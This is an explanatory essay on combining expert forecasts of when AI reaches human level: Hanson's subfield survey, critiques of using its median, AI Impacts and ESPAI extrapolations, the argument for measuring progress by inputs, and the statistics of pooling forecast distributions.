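# Combining expert forecasts across AI subfields: when a median is a sound summary

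## The subfield survey and the question it raised

Nobody can directly measure how far artificial intelligence is from matching human ability, so forecasters often ask the people who build it. Most surveys ask when AI as a whole will reach human level, but some ask each researcher about a subfield, a named area of AI research such as language processing or robotic grasping. The researcher estimates the subfield's fractional progress, which is the share of the distance to human-level ability that it has covered over a stated period. An analyst can turn that share into an arrival date, the date at which the subfield reaches human level, and combine the arrival dates of many subfields into one forecast for AI.

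Analysts usually combine the forecasts by taking the median, which is the middle answer when they are ranked from lowest to highest. Much of its appeal is that a single extreme answer barely moves it. But the middle subfield may have little to do with when AI as a whole arrives, and how closely the two are connected depends on how the subfields relate to one another. A small survey by the economist Robin Hanson, and an objection that the blogger Peter McCluskey made to it in 2016, drew attention to this problem.

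### Hanson's survey

Hanson worked as an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, first at Lockheed and then at NASA's Ames centre. In August 2012 he presented a paper at UAI, a conference for probabilistic methods in AI, and the other talks led him to compare the field with the one he remembered from two decades before. The demonstration that impressed him most was a program that described simple videos in sentences, 26.7% of which human judges rated true.

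In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson guessed that in the probability-related areas he knew best, twenty years of work had covered 5–10% of the distance from the starting point to human-level ability, and that the pace had not noticeably picked up. A few other people at the conference with twenty years in the field roughly agreed. After that, whenever he met a senior researcher at a workshop or private event, he asked the same question about that person's subfield. He added the answers to his post until September 2017.

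| Year | Expert | Subfield | Distance covered in 20 years | Change of pace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2012 | Hanson and a few UAI attendees | Probability-related areas | 5–10% | None noticeable |
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | None noticeable |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | None noticeable |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | – |
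| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 20% | – |
| 2013 | Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | Past human level 20 years earlier | – |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster |
| 2014 | Timothy Meese | Early vision processing in humans | About 5% | Slower |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower |
| 2015 | Margaret Boden | None in particular | 5% | – |
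| 2015 | David Kelley | Big data analysis | 5% | Faster in the last 2–3 years |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Constraint satisfaction | At human level 20 years earlier, now beyond it | – |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | Faster in the last 5 years |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | Faster in the last 5 years |
| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Human-understandable explanation | Under 0.5% | – |

Nine of the fifteen answers fall between 5% and 10%, and the median is 5%. Constraint satisfaction, the high outlier, means finding values that meet a set of conditions at once, as in timetabling. The table leaves out Peter Norvig, who gave no figure. He told Hanson in 2014 that he agreed with both Cardie and Faltings. He said speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable in twenty years, while deeper question answering still had far to go.

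The last column is less settled than Hanson's summaries make it sound. AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence on AI timelines, opens its page *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) by stating that only one respondent had observed acceleration. That was true when the group first published the page. The table further down includes later answers and shows four such respondents. Three of them answered in 2015 and 2016 and placed the speed-up in the years just before. In *AI Phase Change* (2016), McCluskey considered the claim that AI progress had not been accelerating to be among the weakest in Hanson's book on the subject.

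Hanson asked about progress in each field as people had conceived it twenty years earlier. Someone who defines a field in hindsight can draw its boundaries around whatever happened to work, and a survey of fields defined that way would find fast progress everywhere. Fixing the boundaries at the start of the period removes this selection effect. It also keeps in every line of research that has since turned out to be a dead end, and leaves out anything nobody had yet thought of.

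Critics pointed out that fifteen answers from chance meetings make a thin sample. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, reviewed the surveys on AI timelines and cited "people Robin Hanson happened to ask about AI progress" as an example of participants not selected by an objective criterion. Scott Alexander, in *Book Review* (2016), complained that Hanson had passed over published surveys of hundreds of researchers in favour of informal conversations. A larger survey followed in the same year. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports answers from 352 researchers, 21% of the 1,634 authors the survey team contacted from two leading machine-learning conferences.

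Hanson has a defence of his method that does not depend on sample size. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in September 2019, he argued that people who answer a broad, abstract question rely on simple theories and neglect messy detail. In his account, researchers asked when AI will arrive say forty or fifty years, but someone asked about progress on problems they have studied for twenty years remembers the obstacles that remain. He added that survey respondents give much later dates for most people losing their jobs than for the arrival of AI, although the two should happen close together. The argument gives some reason to ask about subfields, but it does not show how to combine the answers.

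### From half of the subfields to AI as a whole

Hanson used the survey in *The Age of Em*, his 2016 book about an economy run by "ems", software copies of scanned human brains. The book assumes that ems arrive before ordinary, programmed AI reaches broad human-level ability, so slow progress in ordinary AI is one of the main supports for its scenario. At 5–10% every twenty years, he reasoned, half of the subfields would take two to four centuries to reach human level. An AI with broad human-level ability would take longer still, because it would probably need human-level ability in most subfields. Hanson gives the same range in his talk *The Age of Em*, but without the step from half of the subfields to most.

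If AI needs more than half of the subfields to reach human level, it cannot arrive before the median date, so the median is a lower bound. Suppose there are eleven subfields and a broadly capable AI needs any eight of them. The median arrival date is the day the sixth subfield reaches human level, when AI is still two subfields short. The median does not indicate how much later AI will arrive. Alexander paraphrases Hanson as calculating "at least 400 years", which treats the top of the range as a minimum and drops the distinction between half of the subfields and AI as a whole.

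The premise that AI needs most of its subfields comes from Hanson's view of intelligence. In the 2019 interview he argued that a mind is capable because it has many tools, each useful over a limited range. He compared it to industry and biology, where most of the value comes from many specific improvements and only a little from the few general ones. If intelligence is like that, no single discovery will be enough, and the slow subfields will delay AI as a whole. He also gave a fair account of the opposing view, that intelligence is fundamentally simple and has a few large pieces, the biggest of which researchers may not have found yet. If that view is right, counting subfields could be badly misleading.

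AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) turns the lower bound into an estimate by extrapolating Hanson's answers. It assumes that progress continues at the average rate people have observed so far, and that "human-level AI will be achieved when the median subfield reaches human-level". The result is 372 years from 2020, or 2392. AI Impacts calls these assumptions simplistic and gives two warnings about the second. A few subfields might reach human level well before the rest and produce something that people would already count as general AI, in which case the median is too late. Some of the subfields that matter might also not exist yet, which would most naturally make the median too early.

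So Hanson and AI Impacts use the same number differently. Hanson treats two to four centuries as the wait for half of the subfields, with AI coming later, whereas AI Impacts treats the wait for the median subfield as the wait for AI itself. AI Impacts offers no argument that the two should coincide, but it was looking for a convenient summary and labelled it as one.

AI Impacts ran the same extrapolation on the larger 2016 survey, the first Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which asked machine-learning researchers which area they had worked in longest and how much of the distance to human-level ability at its tasks the area had covered since they started. The median was 36 years from 2020, a tenth of the figure from Hanson's answers. Experience explains part of the gap. Among the eight ESPAI respondents who had spent at least twenty years in their area, as everyone in Hanson's survey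 had, the median was 142 years. AI Impacts left out answers that put a subfield at 100% or beyond, because it wanted to know how much work remained in the unfinished ones. If AI arrives when half of the subfields reach human level, the finished ones should be counted, and leaving them out makes the estimated date later. The effect here is probably small, since the group used 107 of 111 answers.

In the same data, respondents who named machine learning or deep learning as a whole as their "subfield" had a median of 32 years, against 44 for those who named something narrow such as robotics. AI Impacts remarked that one would expect the reverse, since if the whole field has reached human level, its parts should have too. Hanson's point about abstract questions would explain the pattern. So would a belief that general methods will overtake the narrow fields before those fields reach human level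 on their own. If that belief is right, the median of the narrow fields is the wrong number to look at.

### Approaches and task categories

McCluskey raised this second possibility eleven days after Alexander's review, in *AGI Timelines* (2016), which mostly weighs up the dispute between Alexander and Hanson. He declined to take a side between a rigorous sample and an informal one. He found that writers on forecasting such as Philip Tetlock recommend drawing on several methods, and concluded that forecasters should be glad of both surveys. But he objected to the median, writing that it makes sense if AI progress depends on success in many subfields, and less sense if success in one subfield can make the others obsolete.

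Which of these holds depends on what "subfield" means. It can mean an approach, which is a guess about how to build intelligence, such as neural networks (layers of simple units that learn from examples) or genetic algorithms (which breed and select candidate solutions). Approaches compete, so if neural networks reach human-level ability, nobody needs to wait for genetic algorithms. McCluskey thought genetic algorithms already looked fairly obsolete beside neural networks once researchers compared the two on bigger problems, and he expected a few good approaches to make the median approach look obsolete in the same way.

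"Subfield" can also mean a task category, which is a subset of the tasks that AI has to handle, such as vision or translation. Excellent translation does not help a machine that cannot see, so the slower categories matter under this meaning. McCluskey found it reasonable to look at the median for task categories, and added that he could imagine the slower ones mattering more.

McCluskey also saw a drawback in Hanson's rule of defining fields as they were conceived twenty years earlier, which was meant to guard against fads. He granted that some of the changes since then were fads, but he considered others "increased wisdom", and he expected many of the old subfields to be dead ends because AI had been so immature. The rule does little harm for task categories such as vision, which have stayed the same, but it fills a sample of approaches with ones that researchers have had good reason to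 abandon.

Hanson's list mixes approaches and task categories. McCluskey thought the two gave fairly similar results, and so called it "somewhat plausible" that the median is informative. The table allows a rough check. Probability methods, knowledge representation, big data analysis and the three answers on constraints look most like approaches, and their median is 10%. The other eight answers that name a subfield look like task categories, and their median is 5%. This sorting is debatable, especially for constraint satisfaction, which one could just as well call a kind of task. Moving those three answers to the task group leaves its median at 5% and puts the median for approaches somewhere in the range 5–10%.

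The results are similar, at least on a scale where Hanson's own range spans a factor of two. This suggests only that, if the task categories are what matter, the approaches in the list have not pulled the overall median far from where the tasks alone would put it. The similarity does not show that the median approach is worth knowing, because an approach that has covered 10% of the distance is of little use to a forecaster if a rival is about to cover all of it. McCluskey himself seems not to have relied heavily on the median. He put the chance that Hanson was basically right about the timing of ordinary AI, granting Hanson's assumptions about ems, at perhaps 15%.

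### Two jobs for one median

The list also includes two answers for the same subfield, language, where one of Cardie and Kautz put the progress at 20% and the other at 10%. They were judging more or less the same thing, so at least one of them was wrong. Taking the median of several such answers is a way to settle the disagreement, because the experts' errors partly cancel and the middle answer is a decent guess at the quantity they were all estimating. Pooling answers this way requires no assumption about how the subfields will combine to produce AI.

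Dollar's figure for grasping (under 1%) and Faltings's for constraint satisfaction (past human level) differ for another reason. The two men were describing different things, so both can be correct. A median across them picks out one subfield from a real spread rather than correcting anyone's mistake, and whether that subfield is the right one to watch depends on which subfields AI needs. Any formula that turns the subfields' arrival dates into one date for AI is an aggregation rule, and the median in this second use is one of several such rules.

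More answers per subfield would separate disagreement within a subfield from differences between subfields. If Hanson had asked fifty specialists in grasping, his estimate for grasping would have been much firmer, but the gap between grasping and constraint satisfaction would have remained. With only one or two answers per subfield, the two kinds of spread are hard to tell apart. Rossi put progress in constraint reasoning at 10% and slowing, while Faltings said constraint satisfaction had already passed human level two decades before, and Kautz said it was at human level then and had since passed it. They may have disagreed about the same field, or had different fields or different ideas of human level in mind.

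A median of all fifteen answers combines answers within each subfield and across subfields in one step. This doesn't change the result in Hanson's data. If we leave out Boden, who spoke for no subfield, and pool the answers on language and those on constraints, eleven subfields remain, and their median is still 5%. A different set of chance meetings could easily have changed the result. Ten conversations with language researchers would have pulled the median towards their answers, only because of the conferences Hanson happened to attend.

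## From a progress estimate to a date

Hanson's respondents estimated progress as a percentage of the distance to human-level ability. Converting that percentage to a date requires a large assumption, that the subfield will keep up its past average pace. If it covered a fraction f of the distance in T years, its pace was f/T per year, and the whole distance takes T/f years. Since T of those years have already passed, T/f − T remain. The most common answer in the survey was 5% in 20 years, which implies 20/0.05 = 400 years in total, with 380 remaining.

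AI Impacts has also used a shorter version that skips the subtraction, so 10% progress in 20 years gives an estimate of 200 years. This hardly matters for a slow subfield, since the full formula gives 180. But if a subfield covered half the distance in 20 years, the shorter version gives 40 more years when the full formula gives 20.

The fraction has to be a share of the distance that remained when the period began. Hanson measured from "the starting point of our abilities of twenty years ago", not from the beginning of AI research. A researcher might think her field had come 30% of the way before the period began and another 5% during it. She would then have 65% left, or 260 years at that pace. Her answer to Hanson should be 5/70, about 7%, from which the formula also gives 260 years. If she says "5%", it gives 380. That would be an easy mistake to make in a chat after a conference talk.

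The formula is also very sensitive to small changes in low answers, and most of the answers are low. Raising an answer from 20% to 21% brings the arrival date forward by about five years. Going from 5% to 6% brings it forward by 67 years, and going from 1% to 2% by 1,000 years. People who answer without much thought choose round numbers, and someone who said 5% might have said 4% or 7% on another day, which would put the arrival date 480 or 266 years away.

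AI Impacts' headline figure of 372 years comes from the same formula, but AI Impacts counts from 2020, so it also subtracts the years between the answer and 2020. Mitchell said 5% in 2012, which left 380 years then and 372 in 2020. The median of all thirteen entries for unfinished subfields, counting from 2020, is 374 years. Leaving out the two that AI Impacts lists with a "less than" sign (Dollar's and Husfeldt's) makes Mitchell's 372 the median, so that is probably what the group did. This changes the median by only two years, but the dropped answers are among the slowest in the table, and dropping slow answers because they lack an exact value tends to make the median too early.

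### Hanson's table under different summaries

Counting from the date of each answer makes the summaries easier to compare. The thirteen unfinished entries include Boden's answer for AI in general. The figures below use 7.5%, the midpoint, for the UAI group's range of 5–10%, and count "under 1%" and "under 0.5%" as 1% and 0.5%.

| Summary of the thirteen entries | Years left at the date of the answer |
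| --- | --- |
| Fastest subfield | 80 |
| Mean of the fractions, then converted | 286 |
| Median | 380 |
| Mean of the converted times | 824 or more |
| Slowest subfield | 3,980 or more |

The lowest and highest figures each come from one person. Cardie's estimate of 20% for language gives the 80 years. If she had said 10%, as Kautz did, the fastest subfield would have needed 180 years.

The median comes out the same whether the analyst takes it before or after the conversion. Dividing 20 by a larger fraction always gives a shorter time, so the conversion turns the ranking upside down without shuffling it, and the middle answer stays in the middle. (With an even number of answers there can be a small mismatch, because the median is then the average of two. If the middle answers are 5% and 10%, averaging the percentages first gives 247 years, and averaging the times gives 280.)

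Unlike the median, the mean depends on whether the analyst averages the fractions or the converted times. The average fraction is about 6.5%, which converts to 286 years, but the average of the thirteen converted times is 824 years. The results differ because T/f rises steeply as f approaches zero. The three slowest entries, from Hall, Dollar and Husfeldt, make up about three quarters of the sum of the times but about 3% of the sum of the fractions. For any set of unequal answers over the same period, the mean of the converted times is larger than the time converted from the mean fraction.

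Those three entries are also the open-ended ones. Husfeldt said "less than 0.5%". If he meant 0.1%, his subfield needs 19,980 more years and the mean of the times rises from 824 to over 2,050. If he meant no progress at all, the mean is infinite. The median stays at 380 in both cases, because it depends only on his answer being at the slow end. The mean of the fractions is also fairly insensitive to vague answers (counting all three as zero moves it from 286 to 295), so its weakness is the conversion to years, not the missing precision. The geometric mean, here the thirteenth root of the product of the thirteen total times, gives the same result whether it is taken before or after the conversion. It leaves about 434 years, but a single answer of zero makes it infinite too.

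f has no meaning for a finished subfield such as constraint satisfaction, which had no distance left to cover. We can still include such an answer in a median by placing it at the early end of the list, whereas a mean would require us to invent a number for it. With the two finished entries back in Hanson's table, the median is the eighth of fifteen answers, which is still 380 years. It stayed the same partly by luck, because five people said 5% and so the answers in the middle of the list are the same.

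On a less lopsided list, whether to count finished subfields can change the median a lot. Suppose five of eleven subfields have finished and the other six need 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 more years. The median is 10 years for all eleven and 35 for the unfinished six. Leaving out the finished subfields also moves the predicted date later over time, even if every subfield stays exactly on schedule. Ten years later, one more has finished and the remaining five need between 10 and 50 years. Their median is 30 years, which puts the predicted date 40 years after the first forecast instead of 35.

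### What the 2016 respondents' careers do to the numbers

The first ESPAI asked for the same quantity but defined the baseline more clearly. In the question reproduced in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the starting point is when each respondent began working in the area.

T therefore differs from person to person, so a larger fraction no longer always implies an earlier date, as it did in Hanson's data. Someone who reports 20% after four years implies 16 more years, while someone who reports 50% after twenty years implies 20. The analyst has to convert each answer separately before taking a median, as AI Impacts did, subtracting four more years to count from 2020.

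| Time in the area | Answers | Median years to human level, from 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any | 107 | 36 |
| Under 10 years | 69 | 24 |
| 10 years or more | 38 | 86 |
| 20 years or more | 8 | 142 |

The overall figure happens to match the survey's median direct forecast of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This agreement is hard to interpret because the answers behind the 36-year median vary so much with respondents' experience.

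AI Impacts offers two explanations for the effect of experience. Most of the progress may have been recent, so that newcomers have seen only the fast part, or newcomers may overrate what they have seen. A more mundane explanation is that people could be giving much the same percentage whatever period they are describing, and the formula would then turn longer careers into later dates. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that the median respondent had a career of six years. A six-year researcher whose answer implied the overall median of 36 years would have reported about 13%, and a twenty-year researcher whose answer implied 142 years would have reported about 12%. These figures are only illustrations, because careers within each group varied.

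Similar fractions would be odd if everyone were judging the same subfield consistently. A veteran's period contains the newcomer's period plus whatever the field achieved before the newcomer arrived, so the veteran should report the larger fraction. Similar fractions therefore imply that the two disagree, that they work in different subfields, or that hardly anything happened in the earlier years. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* compared researchers by the number of years since they began their doctorates and found that seniority did not predict their direct forecasts of HLMI, which counts against the idea that veterans are simply more pessimistic. The gap between veterans and newcomers shows up after the fractions are converted to dates. That is a reason to suspect the conversion, but the most experienced group had only eight people, too few to be confident about any explanation.

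The survey also asked whether progress had been faster in the first or the second half of each person's time in the field. Of the respondents, 67% said the second half and 10% said the first (the paper's supplementary table has 65% and 11%). For someone with a six-year career, the second half was roughly the three years before the survey. The answers are therefore good evidence of a burst of progress that began around 2013, but weaker evidence of a long-run trend. Three of Hanson's later respondents also placed a burst at about that time. AI Impacts allows for both readings. If the acceleration continues, the straight-line dates are too late, but if it was a passing burst, the experienced researchers' longer averages may be the better guide.

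A recent burst of progress can change an estimate a lot. Kautz estimated 10% progress in language over twenty years, with a speed-up in the last five. If half of that progress came in those five years, the remaining 90% would take 90 years at the current pace of 1% a year, but 180 years at the average pace for the whole period. The choice of period also matters in Hanson's own field. He saw no acceleration over twenty years, but thought one could fairly speak of deceleration over thirty, because Judea Pearl's 1988 book on probabilistic reasoning had been such a big advance.

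AI Impacts' page compares 69 respondents who named all of machine learning as their area with 70 who named something narrower, but that total of 139 is more than the number of people who answered the question. The number of respondents with under ten years' experience is also 69, so someone may have copied it into the wrong sentence. If the 70 is right, the broad group had 37 members. The medians of 32 and 44 years could still be correct, but with answers this scattered, the twelve-year gap deserves less weight if the broad group had 37 members instead of 69.

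The result is also not strictly the date of the median subfield, because popular areas count for more. The respondents named 42 areas and had one vote each. Chance meetings could skew Hanson's list in a similar way. The survey also covered only machine-learning researchers, so some lines of work in Hanson's table, such as analogical reasoning, had no votes.

### Years or inputs

In 2021 Mark Xu, drawing on interviews with Carl Shulman, published a more fundamental objection than any of these. AI progress comes from researchers, money and computing power, but the formula measures effort in years. All three inputs had been growing fast during the period that Hanson's respondents were looking back on.

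Xu and Shulman explain the problem with a savings account. At 10% annual interest, $1 takes about 241 years to grow to $10 billion. Someone who measures progress in dollars will say the account is a tenth of the way there when it holds $1 billion, after 217 years. Multiplying by ten gives a total of 2,174 years, about nine times the correct figure, although only 24 more years are needed. Someone who measures progress by the number of tenfold increases will say the account is a tenth of the way there when it holds $10, after about 24 years, and multiplying by ten then gives the right answer. Both people extrapolate in the same way, so the error comes entirely from the choice of scale.

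They then ask what another 372 years of business as usual would involve. If the price of computation kept falling tenfold every 7.7 years, as it had historically, a fixed budget would buy about 10^48 times as much. World output growing at 3.5% a year would add a factor of about 10^5, for a total of roughly 10^53 times as much computation for a single training run. GPT-3, the OpenAI language model that they took as the frontier, had used about 10^23 arithmetic operations, so the run at the end of the extrapolation would use 10^76. Xu and Shulman acknowledge that this is beyond physical limits. It is also vastly more than the evolution of human brains can have used, and they conclude that human-level AI can't need anywhere near that much.

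They infer that expert estimates of progress will rise faster as inputs grow, and that the last few multiplications of computing power will cover much of the apparent distance to human level. They use chimpanzees as an analogy. Most people would rate a chimpanzee-level AI as much less than 90% of the way to human level, yet chimpanzees appeared after more than 99% of evolutionary history, and a human brain has less than ten times as much tissue as a chimpanzee's.

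The objection is strongest against the four-century figure. For the 142 years of the experienced ESPAI group, Xu and Shulman get about 10^43 operations, which they consider extremely high but more arguable. The same growth rates applied to the overall median of 36 years give a factor of only about 10^5, which is not obviously absurd. Xu and Shulman still doubt the shorter extrapolations, because part of the recent progress came from tenfold yearly growth in computation for the largest models, which no budget can sustain for thirty years.

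Measuring progress by inputs can push the forecast date later as well as earlier. If growth in computing power stalls, a forecast in units of computation moves later, while a forecast in years stays the same. Hanson has applied this reasoning to the economy. He equates three centuries of AI progress with about twenty doublings of world output, at the present rate of one every fifteen years. If ems arrived halfway through, ten doublings would remain, and an em economy that doubled every month would complete them in ten months. On that account, his "two to four centuries" was partly an estimate of inputs, and Xu and Shulman take him to accept the enormous input requirements it implies.

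But computation may not be what holds AI back. If nobody knows how to build a human-level AI even with unlimited computing power, the size of the 10^53 figure doesn't matter, because the years would go into finding ideas. The surveys give this some support. In 2016 AI Impacts asked researchers to imagine that hardware costs had fallen by a factor of 5 over the past decade instead of the actual 20, which is about half as far on a logarithmic scale. The median answer was that AI would have made 50% less progress. The median reduction was also 50% for halving the progress in algorithms, 40% for halving either training-data effort or funding, and 30% for halving researcher effort. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that when the 2023 ESPAI repeated the exercise, respondents gave cheaper computing the largest effect, but the five inputs were close enough to count against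 the common view that it is the dominant driver. The paper also mentions a suspicious number of answers at exactly 0% and 100%, which may mean that some people misunderstood the question.

The reply weakens the 10^53 argument but gives less support to extrapolating in calendar years. Funding and the number of researchers can grow too, and if ideas are the bottleneck, the natural unit is research effort. Hanson has also suggested that better hardware lets researchers try out new algorithms, in which case ideas and computation aren't really separate inputs. Straight-line extrapolation in years requires all the inputs together to keep producing the same amount of progress each year, on whatever scale the experts have in mind when they say "5%", and a shortage of ideas alone doesn't ensure this.

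Some current forecasters no longer use calendar years as the basic unit. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes a model that sets a threshold for automated coding in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The problem of scale remains. Lifland and colleagues say that people strongly disagree about how fast one common measure of coding ability should rise as effective compute grows, which can lead to vastly different predictions.

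Suppose that the pace in every subfield in Hanson's table doubles every twenty years from the start of the period, instead of staying constant as the original formula assumes. The whole distance then takes 20 × log₂(1 + 1/f) years. The fastest subfield needs 32 more years instead of 80, the median 68 instead of 380, and the slowest about 133 instead of 3,980. The mean falls from 824 years to 72. The doubling rate is invented, and the survey can neither confirm it nor rule it out. At that rate, though, the slowest subfield reaches human level some 250 years before the median subfield does at a constant pace. Aggregation rules only select or blend dates after the conversion from progress estimates, so they cannot correct a conversion that used the wrong scale.

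## Combining several experts on the same subfield

Each subfield needs its own forecast before it can be combined with the others. When a subfield's experts disagree, as Cardie and Kautz did about language, the analyst has to pool their answers into one. Several formulas can do this, and they can give quite different forecasts.

### Forecasts as curves

A single date doesn't show how sure the expert is. Someone who says 2060 may mean 2055 to 2065, or any time this century. A fuller forecast is the cumulative distribution of the arrival date, a curve F that gives, for every year t, the probability F(t) that the subfield has reached human level by then. The curve never falls, and it levels off at 100%, or lower if the expert thinks the subfield may never reach human level. We can use it to find the probability for a given year or the year for a given probability. If F(2060) is 50%, then 2060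 is the expert's 50% year.

ESPAI collects three points on this curve from each respondent. Half are given fixed horizons (10, 20 and 40 years for HLMI) and fill in probabilities, while the other half are given fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and fill in the number of years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* fits a smooth curve to each respondent's three points and then averages the curves.

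### Four ways to pool

The survey team used the mean of probabilities, which is the average height of the n experts' curves at each year:

F(t) = [F₁(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

This formula works on any set of answers, including 0% and 100%, but it barely responds to differences between small probabilities. Tom Adamczewski's 2024 reanalysis of the 2023 ESPAI, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, gives an example. If one expert says 1% and another says 10%, the mean is 5.5%. If the first expert's answer is ten times lower, at 0.1%, the mean only falls to 5.05%.

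The geometric mean of odds responds much more. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), so 1% is odds of 1 to 99 and 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The rule multiplies the n odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back to a probability:

pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

If two experts give probabilities of 1% and 10%, the pooled odds are 1 to √(99 × 9), or about 1 to 30, which is a probability of 3.2%. If they give 0.1% and 10%, the pooled odds are about 1 to 95, which is 1.0%.

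With geometric pooling, if a discovery doubles every expert's odds, the pooled odds double too, so it makes no difference whether the experts update before or after pooling. The mean of probabilities lacks this property, but its pooled chances for the 2040s and the 2050s add up to its pooled chance for the two decades together, which is not generally true of geometric pooling. Christian Genest and James Zidek discussed both properties in their 1986 review of the theory, *Combining Probability Distributions*.

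If one expert says 0%, the geometric mean brings the pooled forecast to 0% whatever the others think, and if another says 100%, the result is undefined. Adamczewski could not use it on the raw ESPAI data, because for nearly every year many of the respondents' curves were indistinguishable from 0 or 1. When he tried capping the extreme answers first, the geometric mean roughly matched the mean of probabilities once he had raised everything below 10% to 10% and lowered everything above 90% to 90%. He considered that cap drastic, because respondents were asked for the years in which the probability would reach 10% and 90%.

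A third option is to average across the curves instead of up them. If Qᵢ(p) is the year in which expert i's curve reaches probability p, the mean of years is

Q(p) = [Q₁(p) + … + Qₙ(p)] / n

Arrival dates have no upper limit, so a few very large answers can greatly raise the mean of the experts' dates. The 2023 ESPAI also asked about full automation of labor (FAOL), when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Among respondents who filled in years, the median answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was 70 years and the mean was about 784,000. About 390 people saw this version, so a single answer of 300 million years would be enough to produce that mean. An expert who thinks the event may never happen causes a worse problem, because that expert's curve may never reach 90%, which would leave no 90% year to average.

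Even when the experts' answers are sensible, the mean of years can make them appear to agree when they don't. Suppose one expert has a bell-shaped forecast centred on 2040 and another has one centred on 2060, each with a standard deviation of five years. Both give the decade from 2045 to 2055 a chance of about 16%. The mean of probabilities also gives that decade 16%, and has two peaks, one for each expert. The mean of years has a single peak at 2050 and gives the same decade 68%.

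Taking the median of the experts' probabilities at each year gives the same curve as taking the median of their years at each probability, at least for an odd number of experts. Suppose there are 101. The median probability for 2050 is at least 30% exactly when 51 or more of them put at least 30% on arrival by 2050. These are the same experts whose 30% year is 2050 or earlier, so the median 30% year is also 2050 or earlier. The same argument works for any year and any probability. It fails for means because they depend on the distances between answers as well as their order, and the distances differ between years and probabilities.

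Adamczewski wrote that this was probably a theorem but he had no proof. Hora and colleagues had already shown that it holds under certain conditions in *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* (2013), and Taylor and Meng prove it for any odd number of curves in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023). With an even number, the median averages the middle two answers, so the two directions can again give different results. With only two experts, the median is the mean, and the pair above would again give 16% one way and 68% the other. In a survey of a thousand people, the middle two answers are usually so close that this doesn't matter.

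The median is also less sensitive to absurd answers than the other three rules. With 101 experts, up to 50 can answer at random or misread the question, and the median will still lie within the range of the other 51 answers. But it can move far within that range. If all 50 bad answers are far too late, the median becomes the latest of the 51 good ones.

### What the median leaves out

Because of the same property, the median does not reflect how extreme a minority's forecasts are. If five of nine experts give a 5% chance of arrival by 2050, the median is 5% whether the other four say 10% or 99%. The mean would be about 7% in the first case and 47% in the second.

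In the 2023 ESPAI this shows up most clearly at short horizons. These are the answers from respondents who filled in probabilities, as Adamczewski tabulates them:

| Question | Horizon | Mean probability | Median probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HLMI | 10 years | 18.3% | 10% |
| HLMI | 20 years | 34.7% | 30% |
| HLMI | 40 years | 54.6% | 50% |
| FAOL | 10 years | 6.0% | 0% |
| FAOL | 20 years | 12.3% | 2% |
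| FAOL | 50 years | 24.7% | 10% |

The median chance of FAOL within ten years is zero, yet at least 15% of these respondents put it at 10% or more. Someone planning for an early arrival would want to know about them, and their answers at least raise the mean above zero.

At long horizons the gap reverses. Most respondents are nearly certain that the milestone will have arrived by then, but a doubtful minority holds down the mean without affecting the median. The median curve therefore starts below the mean curve and ends above it, so it is steeper and implies more confidence about the date. Adamczewski found this pattern for HLMI, for FAOL and for the individual occupations he examined.

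Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, found much the same in a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers. They had planned to use the mean of probabilities but switched to a method based on medians, citing evidence that it is more accurate and less sensitive to outliers. They fitted each respondent's forecast with a curve defined by two numbers, one for shape and one for scale, and took the median of each number separately. The resulting curve was steeper than the mean of probabilities, although both reached 50% in nearly the same year. Because the median shape and the median scale may come from different people, the curve isn't quite a median of forecasts. Zhang and colleagues also attribute part of the steepness to the type of curve they used, which assumes that HLMI is certain to arrive eventually.

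The median is most misleading when the answers form two clusters. Suppose five of nine experts put the chance of arrival by 2080 at 5% and the other four put it at 95%. The median is 5% and the mean is 45%. If one expert moves from 5% to 95%, the median jumps to 95%, while the mean rises to 55%. The mean matches nobody's view, but the median leaves out the smaller group and makes it look as though one expert's change of mind had settled the question. The FAOL forecasts for 2080 and 2100 follow this pattern, with large clusters near zero and near 100%.

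Less extreme clustering can also make the median jump, because people tend to answer in round numbers. ESPAI respondents have estimated the probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), one version of the question in 2023 had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. In the next survey, which ran in December 2024, the median was 10% and the mean 18.3%, according to the Hungarian news article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026). So the median doubled while the mean rose by about two points. Across all three versions of the question in the later survey, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. If two in every hundred respondents had switched to an answer below 10%, the median would have dropped below 10% too, though the group's views would have hardly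 changed.

### Adamczewski's reanalysis

Adamczewski's summary of the 2023 ESPAI uses the median and gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. His 50% date is 26 years later than the published 50% date for HLMI, which was 2047. Replacing the mean with the median was one of four changes he made, and most of the shift comes from another of them.

He merged the answers about HLMI and FAOL, weighting the two questions equally, because he considered them nearly the same question in different words. Their published 50% years were almost seventy years apart. He had noticed that writers who cited the survey mostly picked the earlier date, for HLMI. Of seven academic works he found that quoted either result, six gave only HLMI and one gave both.

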